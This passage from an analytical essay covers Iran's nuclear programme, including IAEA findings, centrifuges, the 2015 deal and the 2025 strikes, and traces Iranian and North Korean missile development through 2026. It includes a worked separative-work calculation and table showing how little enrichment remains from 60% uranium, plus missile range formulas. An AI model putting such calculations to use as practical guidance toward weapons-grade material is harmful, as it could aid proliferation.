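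Iran denied that the plan had ever existed, but some of its explanations did not match what inspectors found. It said it had developed the detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and in 2014 it gave inspectors a list of five such accidents. The agency found that the accidents did not fit the dates of the detonator project and had nothing to do with it. At Parchin, a military site, satellite images from 2000 supported reports that Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosive tests. In February 2012 the agency asked to visit. Over the next three years Iran rebuilt parts of the building, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground around them. When inspectors entered in September 2015, the chamber was not there, and their samples did not fit Iran's account that the building had stored chemicals.

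The IAEA concluded that Iran had a structure suited to coordinating weapons work until the end of 2003, when it halted the Amad Plan. Some incomplete computer modelling continued between 2005 and 2009. In a passage reproduced in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the agency found no credible sign of relevant work after 2009, and judged that Iran's weapons work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some skills. Parts of the project look amateurish. For example, its process for making uranium salts was technically flawed, and worse than the one Iran's declared civilian programme already had.

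Later evidence suggests that the 2015 verdict somewhat understated Iran's weapons work. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive from a Tehran warehouse, and researchers who studied it found plans for five warheads. Iran calls the archive a fabrication. Inspectors who followed up on some of the sites found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. In 2015 the agency had thought that any nuclear material in the Amad Plan would be too little to show up in the accounts. By May 2025 it had reported nuclear material and activities that Iran had failed to declare, and on 12 June 2025 its board found that Iran had breached its obligations. The organised project probably went further than feasibility studies, but there is still no public evidence that it produced a working device or that Iran restarted it.

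### Better centrifuges and the 2015 deal

Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, copied an old Pakistani design and is inefficient. Each one does less than one unit (one kilogram) of separative work a year, while North Korea claimed about four for each of its machines in 2010. The IR-1 also breaks easily, and the journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) that Iran normally had to replace up to a tenth of its centrifuges each year.

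Iran made up for the low quality of its centrifuges by installing more of them. It had about 3,000 at Natanz by late 2007 and about 8,700 two years later. In 2009 Western leaders revealed a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. By the time of the 2015 deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was running roughly half of them. About 1,000 of those installed were IR-2ms, a newer type with a carbon-fibre rotor that can spin faster and enrich uranium several times as fast.

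The deal, negotiated with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, lowered these numbers and limited what Iran could do with the machines that remained:

- For ten years Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s at Natanz.
- For 15 years it could enrich to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas and do no enrichment at Fordow.
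- It had to take the core out of an unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak and fill it with concrete.
- Inspectors could watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts for 20 years and follow uranium from the mine for 25.

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. The IAEA monitored the deal from January 2016 and repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Critics, above all in Israel and the US Congress, objected that the limits would expire, that Iran could go on developing better centrifuges and that the deal did not cover its missiles. Supporters thought a decade or more of verified limits was worth having, because Iran could otherwise have started expanding its nuclear programme at once.

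Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later, Iran began abandoning its own commitments in stages. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) dates the first step to 8 May 2019 and the end of all compliance to 23 February 2021. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has enriched uranium to that level. In June 2022 Iran removed the agency's cameras, and inspectors permanently lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors it was making.

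In June 2025, just before the war, Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades. That was only slightly more than it had ten years earlier, but many were now newer models: IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s. The IR-6, the best of them, does perhaps five or six times the enrichment work of an IR-1. Iran has not published failure rates for the newer machines.

### How little work was left

The standard formula for separative work shows why a stock at 60% alarmed inspectors. It gives each batch of uranium a value that depends on *x*, the share of uranium-235 in it:

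V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

The work an enrichment plant must do is the value of the enriched uranium plus the value of the leftover uranium, minus the value of the starting uranium, with each value multiplied by that material's weight in kilograms.

Suppose a state wants 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium, starting from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaving waste at 0.3%. It needs 5,456 kg of natural uranium, of which 5,431 kg ends up as waste. The formula gives 44 + 31,345 − 26,566, or about 4,820 units. Starting from uranium that is already partly enriched takes far fewer units.

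| Starting material | Amount needed | Work still to do | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,456 kg | 4,820 units | None |
| 5% | 477 kg | 1,390 units | 71% |
| 20% | 114 kg | 460 units | 90% |
| 60% | 38 kg | 113 units | 98% |

A state in a hurry would extract less of the uranium-235 from the last batch. If it left the waste at 10% enrichment, it would need 40 kg of the 60% material but only about 67 units of enrichment work, so nearly 99% of the work would already be done.

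The 2015 deal kept Iran just over a year away from making material for one bomb if it started from natural uranium, because the 5,060 IR-1s it permitted could do only about 4,500 units a year. A single cascade of about 170 IR-6s could do the last 67 units in about a month.

The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By that measure, Iran's estimated 440.9 kg was enough for 10.5 bombs, usually given as ten. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this, also enough for about ten, and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The stock grew by 32.3 kg, about three-quarters of a bomb's worth, in the last four weeks before the strikes.

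### Sabotage, killings and bombing

The best-known attempt to slow Iran before the bombing was Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers found in 2010 and journalists traced to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges. That estimate is consistent with IAEA counts of the machines enriching uranium, which fell from about 4,900 in May 2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010.

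Obama administration officials privately claimed that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, according to David Sanger of the New York Times. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that its effect was much smaller. Production figures support her view. About 4,800 centrifuges were enriching again by November 2010, and Iran's total output of low-enriched uranium had grown from about 1.8 tonnes to 3.2 tonnes in a year. Iran would probably have expanded faster without the worm, but these figures show little sign of a two-year delay.

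Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, and in November 2020 they killed Fakhrizadeh. Iran blamed Israel, which rarely comments. In June 2025 Israel openly killed more than a dozen others. Supporters of the killings argue that weapons work depends on experience that a successor cannot get from documents. That may be right, and the loss of so many scientists at once in 2025 could matter a good deal, but outsiders cannot measure the effect. The effect on enrichment was easier to see. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections. Iran began enriching to 60% within days of sabotage at Natanz in April 2021.

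The strikes of June 2025 did far more physical damage. Israel began attacking on 13 June, and the United States bombed three sites, including Fordow, on 22 June. The IAEA judged from satellite images that Fordow had probably suffered very significant damage, that bombs had hit the underground halls at Natanz, and that several workshops for centrifuge parts had been hit or destroyed. The strikes also damaged the area at Isfahan for making uranium metal, which Iran would need for a weapon.

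Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The estimates differ partly because rebuilding an industry of 20,000 centrifuges would take years, while finishing the enrichment of existing material would need one or two hidden cascades, if Iran still has them and can reach the uranium.

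Iran can probably reach some of its uranium enriched to 60%. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take special measures to protect its equipment and materials. Much of the 60% stock was in tunnels at Isfahan, and by February 2026 the agency and Western governments believed most of it had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. That month the agency saw regular traffic at the tunnel entrance.

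There is limited public evidence of further nuclear damage from the war that began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant near Arak. Iran also reported four attacks on the Bushehr site, and the agency found a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* reported that the agency's overall assessment had barely changed after three months of fighting. In June Grossi said the "widespread impression" was that the enriched uranium was still near Isfahan (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). According to reports that month, Iran had collapsed tunnels leading to it and booby-trapped the entrances (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran fortifies cache of near bomb grade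 enriched uranium*). If so, a raiding party would find the uranium harder to seize, but Iran would also need more time to use it.

The bombing also ended almost all inspection. IAEA staff, who had been visiting the sites nearly every day, left in June 2025, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. A September agreement in Cairo let inspectors back into some undamaged sites, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November 2025, after the return of UN sanctions and a critical resolution by the agency's board. The agency has had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so nobody outside Iran knows how many spare machines survived. Iran told the agency on 12 June 2025 that it was setting up a fourth enrichment site at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it the next day, but the attacks began that day. They have never entered the site and still do not know exactly where it is.

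Of all these measures, the 2015 deal has the clearest record of slowing Iran. It removed most of the enriched uranium and two-thirds of the centrifuges, and inspectors could verify the removal. The 2025 strikes may have delayed Iran for longer, but no one can confirm that without inspections.

### Why Iran did not build a bomb

Iran's leaders seem to have chosen to stay just short of a weapon. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003 because of international scrutiny and pressure. By then the Natanz enrichment plant was public knowledge, IAEA inspectors were questioning Iran, and American troops had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighbouring Iraq, claiming that he had banned weapons. As late as March 2025 the agencies still judged that Khamenei had not ordered the programme to restart.

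Analysts call this policy hedging. A state that could build a bomb quickly gets some of the deterrence and bargaining power of having one. It also avoids a test, an open breach of the NPT and perhaps an arms race with Saudi Arabia. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, came close to describing this policy in 2024, when he said that Iran had the capacity to make a bomb but had not decided to, and that it would change its doctrine if its existence were threatened. Khamenei had also declared nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam. Western governments disagreed about how seriously to take the ruling, but it gave Iranian officials who opposed a bomb a strong argument.

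Fear of attack also discouraged Iran from building a bomb. If Iran had enriched uranium from 60% to 90% at a declared plant, inspectors would probably have noticed within days, and Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria on less evidence. The risk of attack would have been highest in the weeks before Iran finished a bomb.

Technical limits are a weaker explanation for the later years. They mattered a great deal before about 2010, when Iran had neither enough enriched uranium nor reliable centrifuges. By 2022 it had enough uranium for a weapon if it were enriched further. It would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, finish a design and fit the weapon to a missile. Estimates of the time needed ranged from several months for a crude device to a year or two for a missile warhead, which is long enough to discourage a state that expects to be detected.

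Hedging served Iran fairly well until 2025. It won relief from sanctions in 2015 and gave Tehran something to bargain with afterwards. But a stock of uranium enriched to 60% frightened Iran's enemies almost as much as a bomb would have, and unlike a bomb it could not deter them from attacking. Khamenei may have misjudged how long Israel and the United States would tolerate it. His successor can rule differently on whether nuclear weapons are forbidden.

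### Since the IAEA's November report

As of its latest quarterly report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA had still not verified Iran's uranium stock, and Bushehr was still the only site open to inspectors. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

Positions have hardened since then. Grossi told reporters on 18 November that Tehran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider political agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany said no technical obstacle prevented inspection of the damaged sites. Iran, Russia and China first want a complete end to the fighting and guarantees against new attacks.

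Iran is also talking more openly about leaving the NPT. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security commission, said that members had drafted withdrawal bills and could pass one quickly if the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran remains a member, and the treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. Iranian politicians have threatened to withdraw many times, so Azizi's statement is weak evidence of a decision, but North Korea's history is a reason to take it seriously.

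Satellite images have added two sites to those inspectors would like to see. The Institute for Science and International Security reported unusually fast construction of a tunnel complex at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. The complex could be for missiles, but the institute could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Building has also picked up this year at Pickaxe Mountain, a deep underground site near Natanz, according to Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show*. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, could neither confirm nor rule out reports that Iran had moved centrifuges there. On 26 November Trump said the United States had seen no "real activity" at Pickaxe Mountain but would "absolutely" hit it if strikes resumed, according to Rai (2026), in *US could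 hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*. Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying proposals between the United States and Iran.

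## How did both states learn to build long-range missiles?

Both states started with the Scud, a short-range Soviet missile. North Korea got a few from Egypt around 1980, copied them, and built a larger version that it sold to Iran and Pakistan. Iran improved the missiles it had bought and developed solid-fuel missiles that can reach Israel. North Korea moved on to newer Soviet engine designs, and its biggest missiles could probably reach any part of the United States. Specialists still disagree about how much of this North Korea did by itself.

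### From the Scud to the Shahab-3

The Soviet Union gave North Korea anti-aircraft missiles and short-range rockets in the 1960s but did not help it make them. North Korea set up its own factories for them in the 1970s, probably with Chinese help, and then joined a Chinese project for a missile with a range of 600 km. That project ended after two years, when its main backer on China's Central Military Commission lost his post (Wertz and Lewis, *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, 2013, updated by Lewis in 2024).

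Egypt was the better partner for North Korea. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt had bought Scud-B missiles, which have a range of about 300 km, from the Soviet Union, which later cut off its military aid. North Korea helped Egypt maintain the missiles and received a few of them as part of the arrangement. American documents date the transfer to 1982 or 1983, while Pinkston's 2008 study of the programme dates it to the late 1970s. North Korea first flew its own copies in 1984 and began series production in 1987.

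By then North Korea had a customer in Iran. Iraq was firing Scuds at Iranian cities, and Iran could not get the spare parts and technicians it needed to strike back with its American-built aircraft. Libya and Syria sent Iran a few Scuds. North Korea then shipped it 200 to 300 Scud-Bs and longer-range Scud-Cs by the early 1990s, according to *North Korea-Iran Missile Cooperation* (38 North, 2016), by the missile specialist Michael Elleman. Iran renamed the two models Shahab-1 and Shahab-2. Gerardi and Plotts (1994) estimated that North Korea had made more than 400 Scud-Cs and might have exported as many as 320 of them to Iran and Syria. If those figures are roughly right, North Korea exported most of its Scud-Cs, and the sales helped pay for its next missile.

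North Korea's Nodong missile has an enlarged Scud engine and a wider body. It can carry a 700 kg warhead about 1,000 km, far enough to reach much of Japan. North Korea flew it successfully once, in 1993, and then sold it abroad. Pakistan called its version the Ghauri, and Iran called its version the Shahab-3, which it first tested in July 1998.

Many analysts believe that Pakistan paid for the Nodong with centrifuge technology. The Middle East Forum's *North Korea Is the Head of the Snake*, an advocacy article that gives no sources for its figures, describes the deal as a straight exchange for 20 to 24 centrifuges. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, admitted in 2006 that A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen, but Pakistani leaders have insisted that the state paid for the missiles in cash. Both accounts could be accurate if Khan was trading on his own behalf.

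Iran was disappointed with the Shahab-3's range of less than 1,000 km, so its engineers lengthened the fuel tanks, used aluminium alloy for the body and fitted smaller fins. The new missile, the Ghadr, first flew in 2004. Its range of about 1,600 km lets Iran fire at Israel from deep inside its own territory. Russian and Chinese organisations helped with the changes, according to Wertz and Lewis.

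Some officials and analysts have claimed since then that Iran and North Korea design their missiles together. Elleman tested this by measuring the missiles in photographs. North Korea's later Nodongs have a nose cone like the Ghadr's, so the two countries probably shared at least that design. But North Korea kept the shorter body and larger fins, although it had good reason to want the Ghadr's longer range. Their satellite launchers also look alike, because both use a cluster of four Nodong engines in the first stage. But the North Korean launcher has three stages and the Iranian one two, and they feed their small steering engines in quite different ways. Elleman concluded that the two countries traded parts and probably some test data but did little joint design. The evidence he had then supports that fairly well, though photographs can't show what information the engineers exchanged.

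### How did North Korea manage with so few tests?

Missile programmes usually need dozens of test flights, because engines burn through, stages fail to separate and guidance drifts. North Korea exported the Nodong after one successful flight and put its next missile, the Musudan, into service without flying it.

One explanation is that North Korea was not really developing missiles. Robert Schmucker, a German rocket engineer, argued in 1999 that nearly everything in them came from Russia. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* described a version of this theory in 2000, in which rogue Russian scientists were secretly building Russian missiles inside North Korea. Schmucker's colleague Markus Schiller made the fullest case in *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat* (2012), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research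 institute. He compared the available data with five hypotheses, found reverse engineering implausible, and favoured the view that the programme was largely a bluff, meant to look more threatening than it was. A draft paper by Schmucker and Schiller adds that every other country had outside help with its missiles, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which both used German engineers after 1945. On the conventional view, North Korea would be the only exception.

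American intelligence agencies held the conventional view, judging in 1999 that North Korea had moved on from copying the Scud to designing its own longer-range missiles. Wertz and Lewis list the main arguments for this view. North Korean missiles often differ in important ways from the Soviet originals. The government may have tolerated unreliable missiles and relied on ground tests and computer simulation, which would explain why it conducted so few flight tests. It also spent heavily on foreign machine tools and learned to make its own.

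Exports also help to explain why North Korea tested so little. In 2000, during missile talks with Washington, Kim Jong Il promised to stop test launches, and North Korea launched nothing until July 2006. Iran and Pakistan, which had imported the Nodong, kept flying it during those years. Elleman thought it reasonable to assume that some of their data went back to Pyongyang, so the design had more testing than North Korea's own launches.

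Firm evidence exists of foreign help with one missile, the Musudan. In October 1992 Russian authorities at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport stopped a group of missile specialists from boarding a flight to North Korea. Cole (2000), in *Korea*, put their number at more than 60. Some worked for the Makeyev design bureau in the Urals, whose budget the Russian government had just cut. Makeyev had designed the R-27, a submarine missile that NATO calls the SS-N-6. In 2003 news reports described satellite images of ten similar missiles at an airfield outside Pyongyang, and these became known as the Musudan.

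The airport incident proves only that North Korea was recruiting and that one group failed to leave. But the missile still appeared, so the knowledge must have reached North Korea, probably with other engineers. Arms Control Wonk's *What Is North Korea Capable Of?* (2009) treated Makeyev's help with this missile as settled, and the origin of the Scud and Nodong production lines as the real dispute. Schiller and Schmucker (2016) argued that Soviet and Russian organisations also gave "massive support" in those earlier years.

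The Musudan also shows that a foreign design can be of little use. When North Korea finally began flying it in 2016, seven of eight launches failed. The Soviet designers had placed the engine inside the fuel tank to make the missile short enough for a submarine, and North Korea probably never mastered that layout. It also planned two intercontinental missiles, each with a pair of the same engines. Schilling (2013), in *A Revised Assessment of the North Korean KN-08 ICBM*, judged that the missiles shown on parade were mock-ups, although they were consistent with a real project. North Korea probably never flew either design.

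Foreign engineers and parts probably mattered a great deal up to the early 1990s, and more than American agencies judged in 1999. However, Schiller's idea of a bluff now looks much weaker, because North Korea has flown several types of intercontinental missile since 2017.

### The engine of 2017

On 18 March 2017 Kim Jong Un watched a ground test of a powerful new engine, which state media called the "March 18 Revolution". The engine burned propellants that were more energetic than the Scud's and could stay in a missile's tanks for much longer. Three launches of the Hwasong-12, a missile with this engine, failed in April, and one succeeded in May. By the end of November North Korea had flown two intercontinental missiles, the Hwasong-14 and Hwasong-15, with the same type of engine.

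Elleman, who worked at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, thought North Korea had progressed too fast for an unaided programme. In *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success*, published that August, he identified the engine as a modified RD-250, a Soviet design from the 1960s that a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, had mass-produced. He wrote that no other country had gone from medium-range to intercontinental missiles so quickly, and that North Korea had done so by acquiring the engine abroad. He suggested that poorly paid workers or guards at a storage site in Russia or Ukraine could have stolen a few dozen engines, each less than two metres tall, and that smugglers could have moved them by train. He added that he was not accusing Ukraine's government, as SpaceWar's *NKorean missiles based on motor from ex-Soviet plant* reported.

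Ukraine denied any involvement. President Petro Poroshenko ordered an inquiry under Oleksandr Turchynov, secretary of the National Security and Defence Council, and it unanimously cleared the country. Its experts said that the North Korean missiles contained no RD-250 parts, according to Hromadske's *Ukraine Publishes Report Denying Connection to North Korean Missile Program*. This is hard to accept, because American intelligence and Elleman agreed that the engine belonged to the RD-250 family. In a statement that SpaceNews published, Yuzhnoye, the Ukrainian design bureau Elleman had mentioned, made the more defensible claim that North Korea had received outside help, but not from the bureau.

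Two Ukrainian propulsion engineers offered a stronger defence of Ukraine in RussianSpaceWeb's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm*. Ukraine had spent years trying to restart production of the RD-250 for a space rocket it planned to launch from Brazil, but the project failed after it had spent about $400 million. A search of the Dnipro factory found no combustion chamber fit to fly. A country that could not rebuild the original engine was unlikely to have built a new single-chamber version for North Korea. This answers the charge that Ukraine manufactured the engines, but it does not rule out theft many years earlier from a store in Ukraine or Russia.

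North Korea also appears to have tried to steal the technology. In 2011 Ukrainian police arrested two North Koreans who had approached a Yuzhnoye employee for secret information about rocket engines. Such information could have spared North Korea much of the testing that Soviet engineers had to do. They fired the RD-250 and a related upper-stage engine 391 times in the first phase of development, then spent three more years fixing a vibration that destroyed some of the engines. North Korea could not have done that much testing unobserved.

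American intelligence agencies disagreed with Elleman. *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines Likely Weren't Made in Russia* (The Diplomat, 2017) reports that officials said the design was Soviet, but saw no sign that anyone in Russia or Ukraine had sold or transferred the engines. They thought North Korea could probably make them itself. One source believed North Korea had developed the engine with Iran. The US Treasury said in 2016 that Iranian technicians had travelled to North Korea to work on an "80-ton rocket booster", and an RD-250 produces about 80 tons of thrust. Elleman doubted this connection because 80 tons could equally be the weight of a whole rocket.

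Later events favour the American view on manufacture. North Korea has since used engines of this type in the larger Hwasong-17 and in a space rocket, and a photograph from 2023 shows 28 Hwasong-12s in one factory. A few dozen stolen engines would not be enough for all of these. North Korea very probably makes the engine now, from a design it obtained abroad. It is still unknown whether the first ones, in 2017, were imported.

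### How far can they fly?

North Korea has never flown an intercontinental missile over its full range. It fires them almost straight up so that they land in the sea near Japan, and analysts work out the range from the height. For a missile that climbs vertically to a height *h*, the conservation of energy gives its speed at the start of the coast:

*v*² = 2*GM* × (1 ÷ *R* − 1 ÷ (*R* + *h*))

*G* is the gravitational constant, and *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius. The Hwasong-15 reached an altitude of about 4,475 km in November 2017, which gives a speed of 7.2 km a second and a range of about 9,900 km at the best angle. The formula leaves out the distance the missile covers while its engine burns and the fuel it saves by climbing less steeply. Analysts who included these effects estimated a range of about 13,000 km, enough to reach all of the United States. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18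 reached about 6,650 km in July 2023. The formula then gives 8.0 km a second, slightly more than the speed of a low orbit, which would be enough to reach any point on Earth.

The calculation has one large gap, because nobody outside North Korea knows how much weight the missiles carried. A missile with a light dummy warhead flies higher, so its range with a real warhead would be shorter than calculated.

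Steep flights are also a poor test of re-entry, because the warhead heats up for longer than on a normal path but does not get as hot. In July 2017 a Japanese television camera filmed an object breaking up as it fell, and one American expert concluded that the warhead had failed. Others thought the object was too light to be a warhead and was probably a spent rocket stage. American intelligence believed that the warhead would have survived a normal flight, according to a report cited by Wertz and Lewis. They also point out that every country that has built an intercontinental missile has managed to build a re-entry vehicle for it.

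### Why solid fuel matters

Crews usually have to load a Scud or a Nodong with fuel and a corrosive acid shortly before launch, with tanker trucks around it, which gives an enemy time to find and bomb it. A solid-fuel missile leaves the factory with its propellant already inside, so its crew can drive it out of a tunnel and fire it within minutes. Since 2022 North Korea has said that it also seals liquid fuel into missiles at the factory, which would shorten launch preparation, but these liquid-fuel missiles are still heavy and awkward to move.

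Solid-fuel motors are simple to use but hard to make. A crack or bubble in the propellant can burst the motor, and the risk grows with the motor's size. In the best motors, the propellant is bonded directly to the missile's casing, which saves weight but is harder to do.

Iran began with artillery rockets and then spent more than 20 years on a family of short-range missiles, the Fateh series. Around 2000 it started work on the Sejjil, a two-stage missile with a range of about 2,000 km. Iran tested its first-stage motor on the ground in 2005. The first flight failed in 2007. The second succeeded in 2008 with only the first stage working. Test flights stopped in 2011, before Iran had finished developing the missile, and Elleman could find no clear reason for the halt. The explosion that killed Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam, the general who led the missile programme, came that November, nine months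 after the last known test flight. Iran later built lighter solid-fuel missiles with ranges of around 1,400 km, such as the Kheibar Shekan, and it said it fired a Sejjil at Israel in June 2025.

North Korea made solid-fuel artillery rockets from the 1970s, and in the 2000s it copied the Tochka, a small Soviet missile. Its solid-fuel motors then grew quickly. Its largest known motor before 2016 weighed about a ton. In August 2016 it launched a two-stage submarine missile, the Pukguksong-1, that flew about 500 km. Tal Inbar, an Israeli analyst, said its motors were the same as those of Iran's Sejjil. Elleman disagreed because the Pukguksong's stages are much shorter relative to their width than the Sejjil's, and because such missiles normally use similar propellant. His measurements make it unlikely that Iran supplied the motors, but they do not explain how North Korea learned so fast.

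In April 2023 North Korea launched the Hwasong-18, its first solid-fuel intercontinental missile, and it flew two more that year. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the missile was essentially Russia's Topol-M. Wertz and Lewis agree that the two missiles are similar in size and performance but note significant differences. North Korea launched a larger missile, the Hwasong-19, in October 2024. Iran has never flown an intercontinental missile. Its leaders have said for years that a range of 2,000 km is enough, which covers Israel and American bases in the region.

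| Missile | Origin | Fuel | Approximate range | Flight record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B copy (Iran's Shahab-1) | Soviet Scud from Egypt | Liquid | 300 km | First flown in 1984 |
| Nodong (Shahab-3, Ghauri) | Enlarged Scud | Liquid | 1,000 to 1,200 km | One success in North Korea before 2006, and further flights in Iran and Pakistan |
| Ghadr | Iranian redesign of the Nodong | Liquid | 1,600 km | First flown in 2004 |
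| Musudan | Soviet submarine missile | Liquid | 3,000 km | One success in eight launches in 2016 |
| Hwasong-15 | RD-250 type of engine | Liquid | 13,000 km | First flown in November 2017 |
| Sejjil | Iranian | Solid | 2,000 km | First success in 2008, tests stopped in 2011 |
| Hwasong-18 | North Korean | Solid | 15,000 km | Three flights in 2023 |

### Iranian missiles in war

Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time on the night of 13 April 2024. By Israel's count it fired about 120 ballistic missiles, along with cruise missiles and about 170 drones. American officials estimated that about half of the ballistic missiles failed at launch or in flight. Israel, the United States and their partners shot down nearly all the rest, and a few landed at Nevatim air base in the Negev desert. Analysts at the James Martin Center in California measured the impacts and calculated that the missiles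 typically missed by more than a kilometre.

On 1 October 2024 Iran fired between 180 and 200 ballistic missiles, without the slow drones that had given hours of warning in an earlier attack. Satellite images showed about 30 impacts at Nevatim, but the base kept operating.

In the war of June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days. The Israeli military said it stopped about 86% of those it tried to intercept and let others fall on open ground. The missiles that got through killed about 30 people and hit a refinery in Haifa and the Weizmann Institute, a research centre near Tel Aviv. Israeli aircraft meanwhile hunted the launchers, and Israel claimed to have destroyed about half of them. Iran's salvos became much smaller after the first days. By press estimates, the United States used up around a quarter of its stock of THAAD interceptors, its main land-based defence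 against such missiles.

Israel estimated that Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles before that war and 1,000 to 1,500 after it. Iran fired at Israel again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and also at American facilities in the region. Nobody outside Iran can verify how many missiles remain. Tehran wants the number to sound higher than the governments that bombed its factories and launchers do.

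The Middle East Forum article says intelligence reports found North Korean technology in the missiles Iran fired in 2024 and 2026. In a sense, any missile in the Nodong family, including the Ghadr, contains North Korean technology, so the reports could be right even if North Korea had made no recent deliveries.

A conventional missile that misses by a kilometre is nearly useless against a single hangar, but the same miss would matter much less for a nuclear warhead aimed at a city. The interception figures would matter more, because a defence that stops 86% of missiles still lets one in seven through.

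### North Korean missiles in Ukraine

Russia began firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine around the end of 2023. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) reported that North Korea sent at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. These are Hwasong-11s, which use solid fuel and resemble Russia's Iskander and the American ATACMS. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the wreckage of five of them. It found Korean lettering on parts of one and the number 113 on another. The number probably refers to 2024 in North Korea's calendar, which would mean Russia fired that missile within months of its manufacture.

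Ukrainian prosecutors who studied debris from the first few months said that about half the missiles had lost their course and exploded in the air. In February 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that recent missiles were landing within 50 to 100 metres of their targets, where earlier ones had missed by one to three kilometres. One of MSMT's member governments reported that Russia had sent North Korea data on how the missiles performed, and that this had improved their guidance. In June 2026 the Japanese news agency Kyodo quoted a Ukrainian intelligence official saying much the same, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026).

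These reports come from Ukraine and from governments that oppose North Korea, and none of them has published the measurements. The claim is still plausible because North Korea had never before been able to fire 100 missiles at defended targets and learn where each one landed, and Russia had a direct interest in sharing the results.

### What has Russia given in return?

The evidence is best for conventional weapons. MSMT's members reported that Russia had supplied at least one Pantsir, a vehicle armed with guns and missiles for shooting down aircraft and drones, along with other short-range air defences and jamming equipment. Russia also taught North Korean troops to use drones and clear trenches before they fought in its Kursk region, and delivered far more refined oil than the UN limit allows. Most of these findings each rest on information from a single unnamed member government, so they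 are weaker evidence than an inspector's report would be. Russia and North Korea have both confirmed the troop deployment.

The evidence that Russia has supplied North Korea with fighter jets is weaker. An American admiral said in 2024 that North Korea was due to receive MiG-29s and Su-27s. *The DPRK's War Dividend in Ukraine* (Swanström, Szepanski and Huard, 2026) cites an estimate that Russia had transferred, or was transferring, between eight and 22 aircraft. The wide range suggests that the estimate is not based on a count. North Korea has also tested a radar aircraft that resembles Russia's A-50, although parts of it look more like Chinese designs.

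The most serious suspicions of Russian help concern long-range missiles and submarines. North Korea announced in September 2025 that it had completed the final ground test of a powerful new solid-fuel engine, and Swanström and colleagues think Russian advice could plausibly have shortened the work. They offer no direct evidence. The timing only partly supports them, because the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 first flew five months before North Korea began shipping arms to Russia, which shows that North Korea could already build very large solid motors.

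They make a stronger claim about a nuclear-powered submarine of about 8,000 tons that North Korea has been building at Sinpo, on its east coast. They write that experts generally agree Russia provided the blueprints and the expertise. Their main evidence is how quickly the hull appeared after years of little progress. That is a good reason to suspect Russian help, but it is far from proof.

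## How did they buy what they were forbidden to buy?

Both states bought most of what they needed from ordinary manufacturers, through middlemen who lied about the customer. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan also sold them centrifuge technology itself.

### The Khan network

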